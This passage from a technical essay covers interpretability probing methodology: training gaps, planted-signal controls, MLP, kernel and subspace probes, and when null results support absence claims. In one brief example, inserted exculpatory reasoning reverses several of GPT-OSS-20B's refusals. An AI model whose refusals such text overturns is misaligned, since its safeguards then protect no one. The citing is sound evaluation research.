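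The researchers trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units, whose only input was the confidence. They ran it for 100 epochs and compared two ways of choosing which version to keep. The version with the best validation accuracy came, on average, from epoch 18 and had a training gap of 0.0264 nats (0.038 bits). The version with the lowest validation loss came from epoch 56 and had a gap of 0.0007 nats. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it stays the same when the probabilities change but the answer doesn't.

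The larger gap is almost 40 times the smaller one, in the same training runs and on a problem with a single useful input. It also caused false discoveries. In about half the tests that used accuracy to choose the version, a second probe with extra inputs appeared to find additional information, although Liang and colleagues had constructed the labels so that there was none. The second probe seemed better because the baseline probe had stopped too early.

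### Learning curves and wider probes

An experimenter can look for a training gap by retraining the probe on more and more labels. With the approximation above, an unpenalised linear probe on 1,024 numbers would give roughly these estimates of V-information:

| Labels | Nothing to find | 0.10 bits to find |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 20,000 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

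With 5,000 labels both estimates are negative, so a researcher who stopped there would report a null result in either case. The trend distinguishes them, since one column is heading for zero and the other for 0.10. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many examples are needed to distinguish two probe set-ups. When the claim is that information is absent, a probe trained on shuffled labels would be a natural second set-up. This method fails for a parity code, however, because the curve can stay flat until the probe has found every value.

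Another check is to widen the probe until its results stop changing. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* applied this check using a standard set beforehand. It trained decoders to reconstruct the input of a layer in an image classifier from the layer's output, so it used no concept labels. Each decoder added an MLP to a linear map, and the MLP was 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the output.

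The study set two requirements for its decoders. Increasing decoder width from 4x to 16x had to change the share of variance recovered by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, and at least 90% of decoders had to score below 0.1 when trained on shuffled targets. Neither requirement was met, since only 63% of the 60 cases passed the width test and 58% passed the shuffled-target test. All 21 cases in which the layer hardly compressed its input passed the width test, but only 44% of the other 39 did. The study therefore treats its scores as lower bounds.

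The cases that failed are also the ones where it would be most tempting to claim that information is absent, because the layer has compressed its input and a decoder recovers less of it. The information the decoders couldn't reconstruct may be gone, or a wider decoder might still recover it.

If probes of different widths all score at chance, their agreement is weak evidence, because they can all fail for the same reason, as they would on a parity over many values. Wider probes also have more weights, so they need more labels to train. A full quadratic probe on 1,024 numbers already has more than half a million weights and easily overfits. Widening the probe is most informative when the results start at chance and then rise, since the rise proves that the narrower probes were inadequate.

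### Floors and ceilings

The simplest floor is chance. On 1,000 balanced test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is $\sqrt{0.25/1{,}000}$, or 1.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points. A probe that scores 50% probably has a true accuracy between 47% and 53%. This margin covers only the error in measuring that probe's accuracy, so a better-trained probe of the same form might still score 90%.

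An accuracy of 53% also doesn't determine how much information the probe extracts. If the probe is 53% confident of every answer, it extracts 0.003 bits. If it is certain and correct on 6% of the items and guesses the rest, its accuracy is the same, but it extracts 0.06 bits, over 20 times as much.

The 3-point margin treats the probe as fixed, although different training data would have produced a different probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that resampling the test items with the probe held fixed understates the variance, and it recommends retraining the probe on shuffled labels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that cross-validation widened the spread of chance results, and it set the scale of that spread at 1.4 times the theoretical value. The problem can be much larger. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report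 changes to their own activations, retrained probes 200 times per model on shuffled labels, and the 95th percentile of the results was 12.5 points above chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such retraining into a formal test. If $m$ of $n$ retrained null probes score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + n}$$

The p-value can't be lower than 0.048 with 20 null probes, or 0.0099 with 100. A high p-value means only that this procedure could not distinguish the real labels from shuffled ones. It does not measure the procedure's chance of detecting a concept that is present.

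Chance is often the wrong floor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, defines the floor as what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling as what the whole input can predict. The share of the space between them that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello-GPT, Garg computed a baseline that used only which player had placed each disc, without simulating any flips. It classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the activations reached only 74%, so its score was in effect a null result, despite being far above chance. When discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe scored 99% and the baseline 81%.

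A probe's score can fall because the ceiling, the most that could be recovered from the data, has fallen. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On noisier data, the variance explained by the probe dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the exact ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered went from 78% to 82%, so the score fell because the noisier data contained less information, and the model still represented most of what remained.

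Outside such simulations, researchers have to estimate the ceiling by training a predictor on the input, which has its own training gap. If the floor is 0.1, the probe scores 0.4 and the true ceiling is 0.7, the probe has achieved half of the possible improvement over the floor. If the predictor reaches only 0.5, that share would appear to be 75%. For an absence claim, the estimate is more useful as a check on the labels. If a strong predictor with access to the whole text can't learn the concept from the same 5,000 labels, a failed probe on the activations is hardly evidence about the model.

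### Starting from the model's own weights

Kövér and colleagues found that randomly initialised transformers are strongly biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips, and that this bias persists after training. A probe's starting weights can therefore affect which functions in its family training will reach. The input-recoverability study addressed this on a small scale by starting each decoder as the best linear decoder, with the MLP's output set to zero, so training the wider decoders didn't require finding the linear solution again.

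An experimenter can build a matched probe by copying the model's later layers with their trained weights, adding a linear readout, and training the whole copy on the labels. Until the copied weights change, the probe is equivalent to a linear probe on the model's final activations, so it can quickly find a concept that is linearly readable there. In BlueDot's classifier, a copy of the last three layers would start with the "country" problem almost solved, because the trained third layer already turns the hidden feature into a linear one.

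This also makes having 30,000 weights per label less of a concern. Researchers routinely fine-tune pretrained language models on a few thousand examples, because the weights already contain most of what the task requires.

It is useful to train two copies of the probe on the same labels, one starting from the model's weights and the other from random weights. If only the first succeeds, the second failed because of its training. If both fail, the evidence that the concept is absent is stronger than either failure would provide alone, but training has still explored only two regions of a very large space of possible weights. Both copies could miss a concept stored in a form that the model's training never required it to read.

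Like any large probe, a trainable copy of the later layers may succeed by learning to compute the concept during training. But the better its initialization, the more informative its failure is.

### Planted signals

The remedies so far give indirect evidence about the training gap. A planted signal tests the whole procedure on a code that is certainly there. To plant an equality code, an experimenter gives each example a random label $y = \pm 1$ and a random value $a = \pm 1$, sets $b = ay$, and changes the activations to

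$$h' = h + s\,(a\,u + b\,v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are random directions and $s$ is the strength. Now $a$ equals $b$ exactly when $y = +1$, while neither value alone predicts the label. The experimenter then trains the probe on the altered activations in the usual way and records whether it finds the code. When the best reader's loss can be calculated, subtracting it from the probe's expected loss gives the training gap for that code.

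The alternative is to keep the activations unchanged and generate labels as a known function of them. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing DNA sequences, simulates labels from five real feature columns and checks that its procedure recovers those five. This check helps show whether the procedure would have found an effect of comparable size, and so whether an empty result is worth reporting.

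Other recent work uses the same check on measurements that are not probes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) planted a direction in a real model so that the loss grew as the fourth power of the distance along it. The estimator returned 4.00 for that direction, so its later result of 2 everywhere could be trusted. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes an instrument that failed the check. Just before the reply of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, directions known to carry moral content had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.47 with a subspace for such content, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low overlap at that position therefore could not show that moral content was missing.

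*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tests simplified descriptions of physical systems, contains a rough analogue of the training gap. All 24 genuine descriptions met the paper's criteria when the researchers supplied the right variables, but only 17 met the same criteria when an algorithm had to estimate the variables. The difference came from the algorithm's search.

Finding a few planted signals is weak evidence that a procedure rarely misses them. If a procedure misses a share $m$ of planted signals, it finds all $n$ signals in a test with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $m$ gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence.

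| Planted signals, all found | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 59 signals, a procedure that misses 5% would have a perfect record only 4.9% of the time. If the procedure misses one, the experimenter needs 93 signals to support the same 5% upper limit on the miss rate. When there are no misses in $n$ trials, the rule of three approximates the upper limit as $3/n$. Reblitz-Richardson applies this rule to an experiment in which adding exculpatory reasoning reversed none of seven refusals by GPT-OSS-20B. The upper limit was 43%, so the result was weak evidence that such reasoning doesn't reverse refusals. In a later series, strong versions of such text reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

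These limits assume independent trials, so each plant needs new directions, new labels and a new training run. The experimenter also needs trials with the strength set to zero. One procedure that Liang and colleagues tested reported a discovery in 16 of 20 trials with a planted signal and in 11 of 20 without one, so its detections were very weak evidence of a signal. After they corrected the choice of checkpoint, both the false and the true discoveries disappeared. The corrected comparison found a planted signal of about 0.005 nats in none of 20 trials in either of two settings. A different test, which retrained the probe on many reassigned versions of the extra inputs, found the same signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

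A perfect record at detecting planted signals also shows only that a probe can detect signals at least that strong. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added a known signal to its measurements at increasing strengths. Detection became reliable at 0.710, nearly eight times the real measurements' value of 0.092 on the same scale. The paper therefore makes no claim about weaker signals.

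For a probe, the strength of a planted signal can be expressed in bits. Suppose the planted signal shifts the activations along one direction by a quarter of a standard deviation, up for one label and down for the other. If the noise in that direction is Gaussian and no other direction helps to cancel it, the best possible reader gets 60% of the labels right and extracts about 0.05 bits. An unpenalised linear probe with 5,000 labels has a training gap three times that size, so its loss would not reveal the signal. An experimenter who wants to rule out a signal this weak needs more labels or a better training procedure, and can use planted signals to check whether the change was enough.

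Finally, the miss rate applies only to codes like the planted ones. A probe that finds 59 linear signals might miss every equality code, and one that finds 59 equality codes might miss every parity over 20 values. Suppose that before the experiment, a researcher gives a concept a 50% chance of being absent, a 40% chance of being present in a form like the planted codes, and a 10% chance of being present in a form the procedure always misses. If the procedure misses 5% of codes like the planted ones and has a 5% false alarm rate, a null result raises the probability of absence to 80%. The chance that the concept is present in a form like the planted codes falls to 3%, while the chance that it is present in another form rises to 17%. Testing another 240 planted codes of the same kind would therefore barely change the probability of absence.

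## MLP and kernel probes as stand-ins for later layers

Researchers rarely build a copy of a model's later layers. When a linear probe fails, they more often try a small MLP or a standard kernel classifier. If that fails too, whether the researchers have ruled out a nonlinear code depends on how closely the substitute resembles those layers and how well it can be trained with the available labels.

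### An MLP probe built like the model's own block

For a yes/no concept, an MLP probe with one hidden layer computes the score

$$s(h) = r^\top \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + c$$

where $W_1$ has one row per hidden unit, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $r$ weighs the units' outputs. Calibrating this probe to a transformer's MLP block means copying the block's width (3,072 units in GPT-2 Small) and its activation function, including the gate if there is one. A block also reads a normalised version of the activations, $N(h)$, and adds its output to $h$, so a linear reader after the block sees both. The calibrated probe is therefore

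$$s(h) = v^\top h + r^\top \sigma(W_1 N(h) + b_1) + c$$

The probe omits the block's second matrix because a yes/no readout multiplies that matrix by a single vector, and the product is another vector, $r$. For GPT-2 Small, the probe has about 2.4 million weights, half as many as the block, but it can compute any yes/no score that the block followed by a linear readout could compute. When $r = 0$, the probe is linear.

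The normalisation step is easy to overlook. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, point out that batch normalisation does not change what a linear probe can decode, because after training it rescales each feature by fixed numbers. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it rescales each vector by that vector's own spread. Suppose a block responds when one feature makes up more than half of a vector's length. A single ReLU unit can detect this on normalised vectors, where the threshold is fixed. A probe of the same width may only approximate it on raw vectors, because the threshold then varies with the vector's length, which depends on every number in the vector. Many experimenters standardise each feature across the training set, but this resembles batch normalisation and doesn't reproduce the model's layer normalisation.

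Even a perfectly calibrated MLP probe stands in for only one block at one token, so it can miss a concept that is spread across different tokens or takes two blocks to compute.

### Kernel probes

A kernel probe compares a new activation $h$ with each of the $n$ training activations $h_i$ and adds up weighted similarities:

$$s(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(h, h_i) + c$$

The experimenter chooses the similarity function $k$, called the kernel, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. Finding these weights is a convex problem for the usual loss functions, so a kernel probe, unlike an MLP, can't get stuck during training. Any shortfall comes from the choice of kernel, the penalty on complex solutions or a lack of labels.

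The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(h,h') = e^{-\gamma\|h-h'\|^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. To detect whether $a$ equals $b$, the probe can give the two "equal" points a weight of $+1$ and the two "different" points a weight of $-1$. The score is then $(1-e^{-4\gamma})^2$ when the values agree and minus that when they differ, so the probe works for any positive $\gamma$.

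However, an RBF probe can also fit any labels on any set of distinct activations, and with enough data it can approximate practically any boundary. The best RBF probe is therefore close to an unrestricted probe, and none of its settings corresponds to the width of a block. The values of $\gamma$ and the penalty only determine which boundaries the probe tends to learn when labels are scarce. If such a probe fails, the limits of the model's architecture are not the reason.

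RBF probes have a history in research on syntax. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, noticed that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe learns a distance between words, and they replaced its linear comparison with a kernel without adding parameters. In all six languages they tested, the RBF version with regularisation did significantly better than the linear one. They concluded that part of the models' syntactic knowledge is nonlinear, and speculated that the kernel did well because it resembles self-attention. The algebra shows how far the resemblance goes:

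$$e^{-\gamma\|h-h'\|^2} = e^{-\gamma\|h\|^2}\, e^{-\gamma\|h'\|^2}\, e^{2\gamma h^\top h'}$$

If all vectors have the same length, the RBF kernel is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of the two being compared, like an attention weight before the softmax divides it by the total. The structural probe uses the kernel to compare vectors for words in the same sentence, as an attention head does. An RBF classifier instead compares activations with stored, labelled training examples, which no part of a transformer does.

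The arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul introduced in 2009, is closer to an MLP block. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $h'$, then

$$k(h,h') = \frac{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h')\big]$$

where $w$ is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. A probe with this kernel is equivalent to a linear readout of infinitely many ReLU units whose incoming weights are random. With the same weights of $+1$ and $-1$ on the four points, its score for the equality is $\pm(2 - 4/\pi)$, or about $\pm 0.73$.

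An experimenter can calibrate the kernel by normalising the activations as the model does and appending a constant so that the units have biases. The experimenter can also give the random weights the same covariance as the rows of the block's trained input matrix, which is equivalent to first multiplying the activations by a fixed matrix. If the block uses another activation function or a gate, the experimenter can draw a few thousand random units of that kind and train a linear probe on their outputs.

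The calibrated kernel still lacks units that adapt to the task. A trained block can point two units along $u$ and $v$, the directions that hold $a$ and $b$. The arc-cosine kernel depends only on lengths and angles, so it treats all directions alike. If the activations vary independently along 1,024 directions, $u$ and $v$ are one of 523,776 possible pairs, and the probe needs roughly that many labels to identify the right one. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the probe needs fewer labels, but 5,000 could still be too few. The kernel can therefore fail to learn something that a trained block of ordinary width computes with two units, even though the kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide layer.

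### The price of flexibility with 300 examples

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* measured the disadvantage of MLP and RBF probes when labels are scarce. The probes had to tell which of two groups, such as men or women, a sentence mentioned. They were tested in 72 settings of 300 sentences each, one for every combination of six language models, four pairs of groups and three mixes of sentences. Depending on the mix, 10%, 30% or all of the sentences mentioned a group, and the rest had random labels.

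| Probe | Median change in AUC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Detections out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| MLP, 64 hidden units | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |
| RBF | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |

The MLP probe detected 16 fewer signals than the linear probe, although its median loss in AUC was only 0.015. Most of this difference probably comes from the hardest mix, in which only 10% of sentences mention a group. Even a probe that recognises every one of those sentences has an expected AUC of just 0.595. With 300 sentences, the study's test counts a result as a detection only if the AUC is above about 0.577, which leaves a margin of about 0.018. A loss of 0.015 uses up most of that margin, and a loss of 0.068 is several times larger than it.

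The study shows the drawbacks of nonlinear probes, but it was a poor test of their benefits. When every sentence mentioned a group, linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and group pair, so nonlinear probes could not improve on them. A simulation with the two classes on a sphere was meant to favour nonlinear probes, but noise removed the advantage. In one case, a method that knew the sphere's true geometry had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.933 for a linear probe.

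The RBF result also depends on settings that the researchers did not tune. They used a common default, which for standardised features sets $\gamma$ to one divided by the number of features. If the features were independent, the squared distance between two activations would be about twice the number of features, so nearly every pair would have a similarity of about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the kernel would barely distinguish near pairs from distant ones. Real features are correlated, so the problem is less severe, but a tuned RBF probe might have lost less than 0.068.

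The MLP probe gained more than 0.005 in four settings, all in the 30% mix and three with BERT-base. The largest gain was 0.035. BERT-base's linear probes also fell furthest below the study's theoretical maximum. The study therefore recommends trying a nonlinear probe only when a linear one falls measurably short of its predicted score.

### Successes that reveal the probe's own computation

With plenty of data and a simple input, MLP probes can have the opposite problem and succeed everywhere. Kim and Kim probed PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. It divides a series into patches of 16 points and turns each patch into a token with a linear map plus a shift. One label was volatility, defined as the quartile of the variance of a patch's points, so chance accuracy is 25%. The table compares linear probes with MLP probes that had 128 ReLU units, before the first layer and across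 that layer's MLP block.

| Dataset | Linear, at the embedding | Linear, change across the block | MLP, at the embedding | MLP, change across the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 38.9% | +34.5 | 99.0% | −0.2 |
| ETTh1 | 37.6% | +2.9 | 95.5% | −0.4 |
| Weather | 33.6% | +24.0 | 99.1% | −0.3 |
| Electricity | 41.6% | +30.5 | 97.5% | +0.2 |

The results were similar for two other properties that a linear map of the patch can't compute: how rough the patch is, and how evenly its energy is spread over frequencies. The MLP probes reached 91% to 99% at the embedding for all three. Kim and Kim explain that the embedding preserves the 16 original points, so the probe can recover them and compute the variance from them. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model has computed the variance.

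An MLP probe is the right choice for a claim about what PatchTST could compute, because the model's own MLP blocks come next. What the trained model does compute can differ greatly. On ETTh1, an MLP probe read volatility with 95.5% accuracy before the MLP block, but the block raised a linear probe's accuracy by only 2.9 points. After the last layer, PatchTST makes its forecast with a linear map, so a linear probe has the right form there.

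Kim and Kim call their MLP probe "matched" because they trained it in the same way as the linear probes. They did not fit the probe's design to the block, which uses the smoother GELU function rather than ReLU.

A second study, Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), compared MLP probes with the logit lens, a native readout because it uses the model's own trained output map. Billa gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and trained an MLP with 512 hidden units to correct the activations before they went into the same frozen output map. Each readout's score is for its best layer.

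| Task | Logit lens | Trained MLP and output map | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 71.1% | 95.4% | 77.8% |
| Arithmetic | 68.6% | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Word changes | 51.2% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Analogies | 45.1% | 62.9% | 71.6% |
| Geography | 28.0% | 100.0% | 60.1% |

Billa interprets a large gap between the first two columns as a sign of nonlinear coding. But the MLP differs from the logit lens both in being nonlinear and in being trained on the task. A tuned lens, which adds only a learned linear map and a shift, raised the geography score at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%. Even if the MLP answered every question correctly at that layer, the tuned lens would close 59% of the gap without a nonlinear step. Billa trained the tuned lens on general text, and a linear correction trained on the geography prompts might have closed more.

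The MLP's perfect score in geography is also hard to interpret because Gemma was right only 60.1% of the time on the same task. The MLP may have found answers that Gemma encoded but did not output, or it may have learned them from its training prompts. The second explanation is possible because answers recurred often, with "Spanish" correct for 56 of the 564 prompts.

The result was the reverse on analogies, where the MLP reached 62.9% and the model, working from the same kind of activations, answered 71.6% correctly. The MLP had about 2.4 million weights but fewer than 300 training prompts for this task, and it read only one token. The model's remaining layers produced the correct answer in at least some of the cases where the MLP failed, so a researcher who took those failures as evidence that the answers were unavailable would have been wrong in those cases.

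### An absence claim defended with an MLP

The text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, condenses a whole caption into the vector at the end-of-text token. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) used an MLP probe to support their claim that this vector keeps very little information about spatial relations such as "on" and "beneath".

To test this, they trained probes on captions of up to five sentences to identify one of 16 relations. They then changed the relation in held-out captions, for example from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probe gave the new answer. The score is the share of edited captions that the probe labelled correctly, minus the 1/16 expected by chance. For comparison, they gave the same probes simple word counts for each caption.

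| Input to the probe | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | +0.045 | +0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | +0.057 | +0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (the last) | +0.066 | +0.086 |
| Word counts | +0.359 | +0.218 |

Garg and Shani argue that the small gain at layer 12 makes a nonlinear code unlikely. The results on word counts are a reason for caution. Word counts certainly contain the relation, but the MLP lost 39% of the signal that the linear probe recovered from the same captions. An MLP of this size can approximate any linear probe, so its lower score must come from training. It had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Fewer than 1,000 training captions remained after the researchers set aside a fifth of them to decide when to stop.

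At layer 2, the MLP scored nearly five times as high as the linear probe, so it could find a nonlinear signal in CLIP's activations with the same number of captions. This advantage had gone by layer 10. The MLP's low score at layer 12 is therefore good evidence against a nonlinear code as strong and as easy to learn as the one at layer 2. It is weaker evidence against a fainter or more complicated code, and Garg and Shani acknowledge that they can't exclude nonlinear coding entirely.

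The linear probe may be the better test of what CLIP itself can do. After layer 12, the model projects the vector and compares the result with an image's vector, so little nonlinear computation remains apart from normalisation. A linear probe roughly matches that step. The MLP result becomes important if another network takes the vector as input.

The scoring method also overstates how much information about the relation is missing. The nouns in an edited caption stay the same and still suggest the old relation, so a probe that relied partly on nouns during training will often give the old answer. Shortening each caption to the edited sentence raised the linear score at layer 12 from +0.066 to +0.487, so the vector can encode the relation when the caption contains less other information. At the tokens of the relation word, a linear probe scored +0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. The loss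 is in the summary vector for long captions, and the text encoder as a whole still has the information.

### When a second null result adds evidence

How much an MLP probe's failure adds to the evidence from a linear probe's failure depends on how likely the MLP is to find a nonlinear code if there is one. Suppose that a concept initially has a 50% chance of being absent, a 25% chance of being present in linear form and a 25% chance of being present in a form that linear probes miss. Suppose also that each probe has a 5% false alarm rate and that the linear probe finds 95% of linear codes. When the linear probe fails, the probability of absence rises to 66%. Now assume that an MLP probe finds both kinds of code equally often and that its errors are independent of the linear probe's. If it fails too, the probability of absence is as follows.

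| Codes the MLP finds when they are present | Probability of absence after both fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 67% |

In the last row, the second probe gives the researcher almost no information. It also nearly doubles the false alarm rate, to about 10%, if either probe's success counts as a detection.

An experimenter can estimate the MLP's chance of success by testing it on planted equality codes, and should also test it on codes that a linear probe can read. If the MLP fails to read the linear codes, as it partly did with the word counts, the experimenter should fix the training before interpreting a null result. One way is to start training from the fitted linear probe, with the $v^\top h$ term in place.

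A good detection rate still doesn't make the probe a substitute for the model's next block. The MLP probes for BERT-base and Gemma-2-2B had 64 and 512 hidden units, far fewer than the blocks in those models, so their failure doesn't show what a full-width block could read. A wider probe would need more labels, and with 300 sentences it would probably do worse. With so few sentences, it is better to collect more labels or report only the linear result.

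Kernel probes are most useful as a check on the MLP's training. If an arc-cosine probe finds the concept on new examples and an MLP of the block's width does not, the MLP's training has probably failed, since the kernel's success shows that ReLU units can extract the information. If both fail, an optimisation problem is less likely, but only for codes the kernel could have learned from the available labels. An RBF probe's failure is weaker evidence, because its form is not tied to the model's and a poor choice of $\gamma$ alone can cause it to fail.

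## Low-rank and low-degree probes as stand-ins for later layers

A probe as wide as a model's own MLP block has millions of weights, and a few thousand labels are often too few to train it. Researchers can shrink a probe in two ways. They can train it on only a few directions of the activations, or they can give it every direction but let it multiply only a few pairs of linear readings:

$$s(h) = g(B^\top h), \qquad s(h) = w^\top h + c + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\alpha_r\,(u_r^\top h + b_r)(v_r^\top h + b'_r)$$

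The left-hand formula defines a subspace probe, where $B$ holds $k$ directions and $g$ is any classifier. The right-hand formula defines a quadratic probe of rank $R$. For activations 1,024 numbers long, a rank-1 quadratic probe has 3,076 weights, while one that can use every product of two of those numbers has 525,825.

A null result from either probe supports an absence claim only if the later layers are under the same restriction.

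### Directions that a component does not read

An attention head or MLP block receives activations through its input matrices, so a direction that all of those matrices map to zero can't affect its output. In BERT-base, each head's query, key and value matrices have 768 columns and 64 rows each, or 192 rows in total, so at least 576 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on the head. Projecting the activations onto the remaining dimensions removes nothing that the head could use.

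This reduction disappears for larger parts of the model. A layer's twelve heads have 64 dimensions each, or 768 in total, so their value matrices together normally cover the entire space. The MLP block's input matrix has 3,072 rows and normally covers the space by itself. In models such as GPT-2, normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries before any component reads the vector, but this removes only one direction.

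A small weight on a large activation can matter more than a large weight on a small one, so keeping only the directions to which a component gives large weights can discard directions that matter. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found that the inputs to one GPT-2 block had about 30 million times as much variance along their widest direction as along their narrowest, which is a factor of about 5,500 in standard deviation.

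Keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most is also risky. Lee and Kondor probed Pythia-410M, a small open language model, for whether a word was singular or plural. A linear probe on all 1,024 numbers reached a balanced accuracy of 92.9%. A quadratic probe on the 64 directions of greatest variation reached only 85.5%, although it could represent any linear rule on those directions. Some of the signal probably lay in the dropped directions, though overfitting may also have contributed to the gap.

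*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a probe that reads the board state from Othello-GPT's activations with 99% accuracy. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a vector of 52 numbers and each of the three possible states a vector of two numbers, and combines these vectors with $52 \times 2 = 104$ linear readings of the activations. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe. Its success shows that a 104-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional activations is enough to recover the board. If it had failed, the later layers might still have been able to recover the board, because nothing limits them to 104 dimensions.

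### Directions that change the output

An experimenter can use gradients to derive a subspace from all the later layers at once. For each example, they compute the gradient $\nabla_h F$, which measures how some output quantity $F$ responds to small changes in the activations $h$. Singular value decomposition then gives the main directions of these gradients, which span the subspace.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives some support to this kind of selection. It used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features. It then ranked the features in two ways: by their weight in a linear probe, and by how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responded to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped substantially more answers than removing the same number of features that ranked highly only by probe weight.

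However, gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose a later unit computes $\sigma(10p)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Flipping $p$ from $+1$ to $-1$ takes the unit from almost 1 to almost 0, but the slope at both values is below 0.0005. A direction with a constant slope of 0.01 would rank far higher, although the same flip along it changes the output by only 0.02. A gradient subspace can therefore leave out a direction that the model depends on.

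The choice of $F$ can also make the gradient subspace depend on the label. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gave Pythia models prompts that paired names with words and then asked for the word belonging to one name. At five model sizes, the advantage of a probe on a middle layer's full activations over a probe on a gradient subspace grew during training. $F$ was the margin in favour of the correct answer, so the gradients point towards whatever would help that answer, whether or not the model normally uses those directions. The paper therefore says that this comparison can't identify the model's natural output mechanism, although the growing gap might suggest that the models were accumulating information they did not use. A related comparison, with a subspace built from the average activation for each answer, showed a clear trend at 1 and 1.4 billion parameters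 but not at 6.9 billion.

An experimenter can avoid using the label by taking gradients of the output scores themselves. But a language model has tens of thousands of output scores, and their gradients could again span nearly the whole space.

### Future information in a robot's action-sensitive directions

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a gradient subspace to Fast-WAM, a robot controller made of two transformers. One processes the camera image, and the other generates the robot's movements while reading the first one's activations through attention. During training, the image network also learns to predict future frames, but the robot doesn't generate these frames in use. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the movement network reads what the image network has learned about the future.

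At each of the 30 layers, they took the gradients of the action loss and kept the eight main directions out of 3,072. They then trained a linear probe on these directions to predict how the scene was about to change. For comparison, they trained probes on eight random directions, drawn to favour those in which the activations vary most. The table gives the share of variance each probe explained.

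| Layer | All directions | Eight random | Eight action-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The deeper layers held more information about the future, but less of it lay in the directions that most affect the robot's actions. The shortage is only relative, since the last probe still explained 41% of the variance. The eight directions captured at most 45% of the squared gradient at layer 29, so more than half of the movement network's sensitivity was to other directions. The researchers also summed the gradients over all image tokens, so opposite effects at different tokens could have cancelled out.

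Wang and colleagues therefore also erased 128 to 192 directions that encoded the future and measured how much the robot's actions changed. In layers 18 to 21, the actions changed by 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the difference between two runs with fresh random noise. Erasing the same number of random directions changed them by 0.25. The researchers call the two effects nearly indistinguishable, although erasing the directions that encoded the future had the larger effect in all five groups of layers they list.

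A subspace can also be estimated from differences between activations, without reference to later layers, and a null result may then mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for a direction separating text from images in the multimodal model Chameleon-30B. They first estimated it without running real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Estimating it from real images gave a noticeably different direction, and removing that one from the middle layers hurt a text-only navigation task 33 percentage points more than a logic task.

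### Why coordinates lead to polynomials

Lee and Kondor's requirement that a change of coordinates leave the probe family unchanged also matters for null results.

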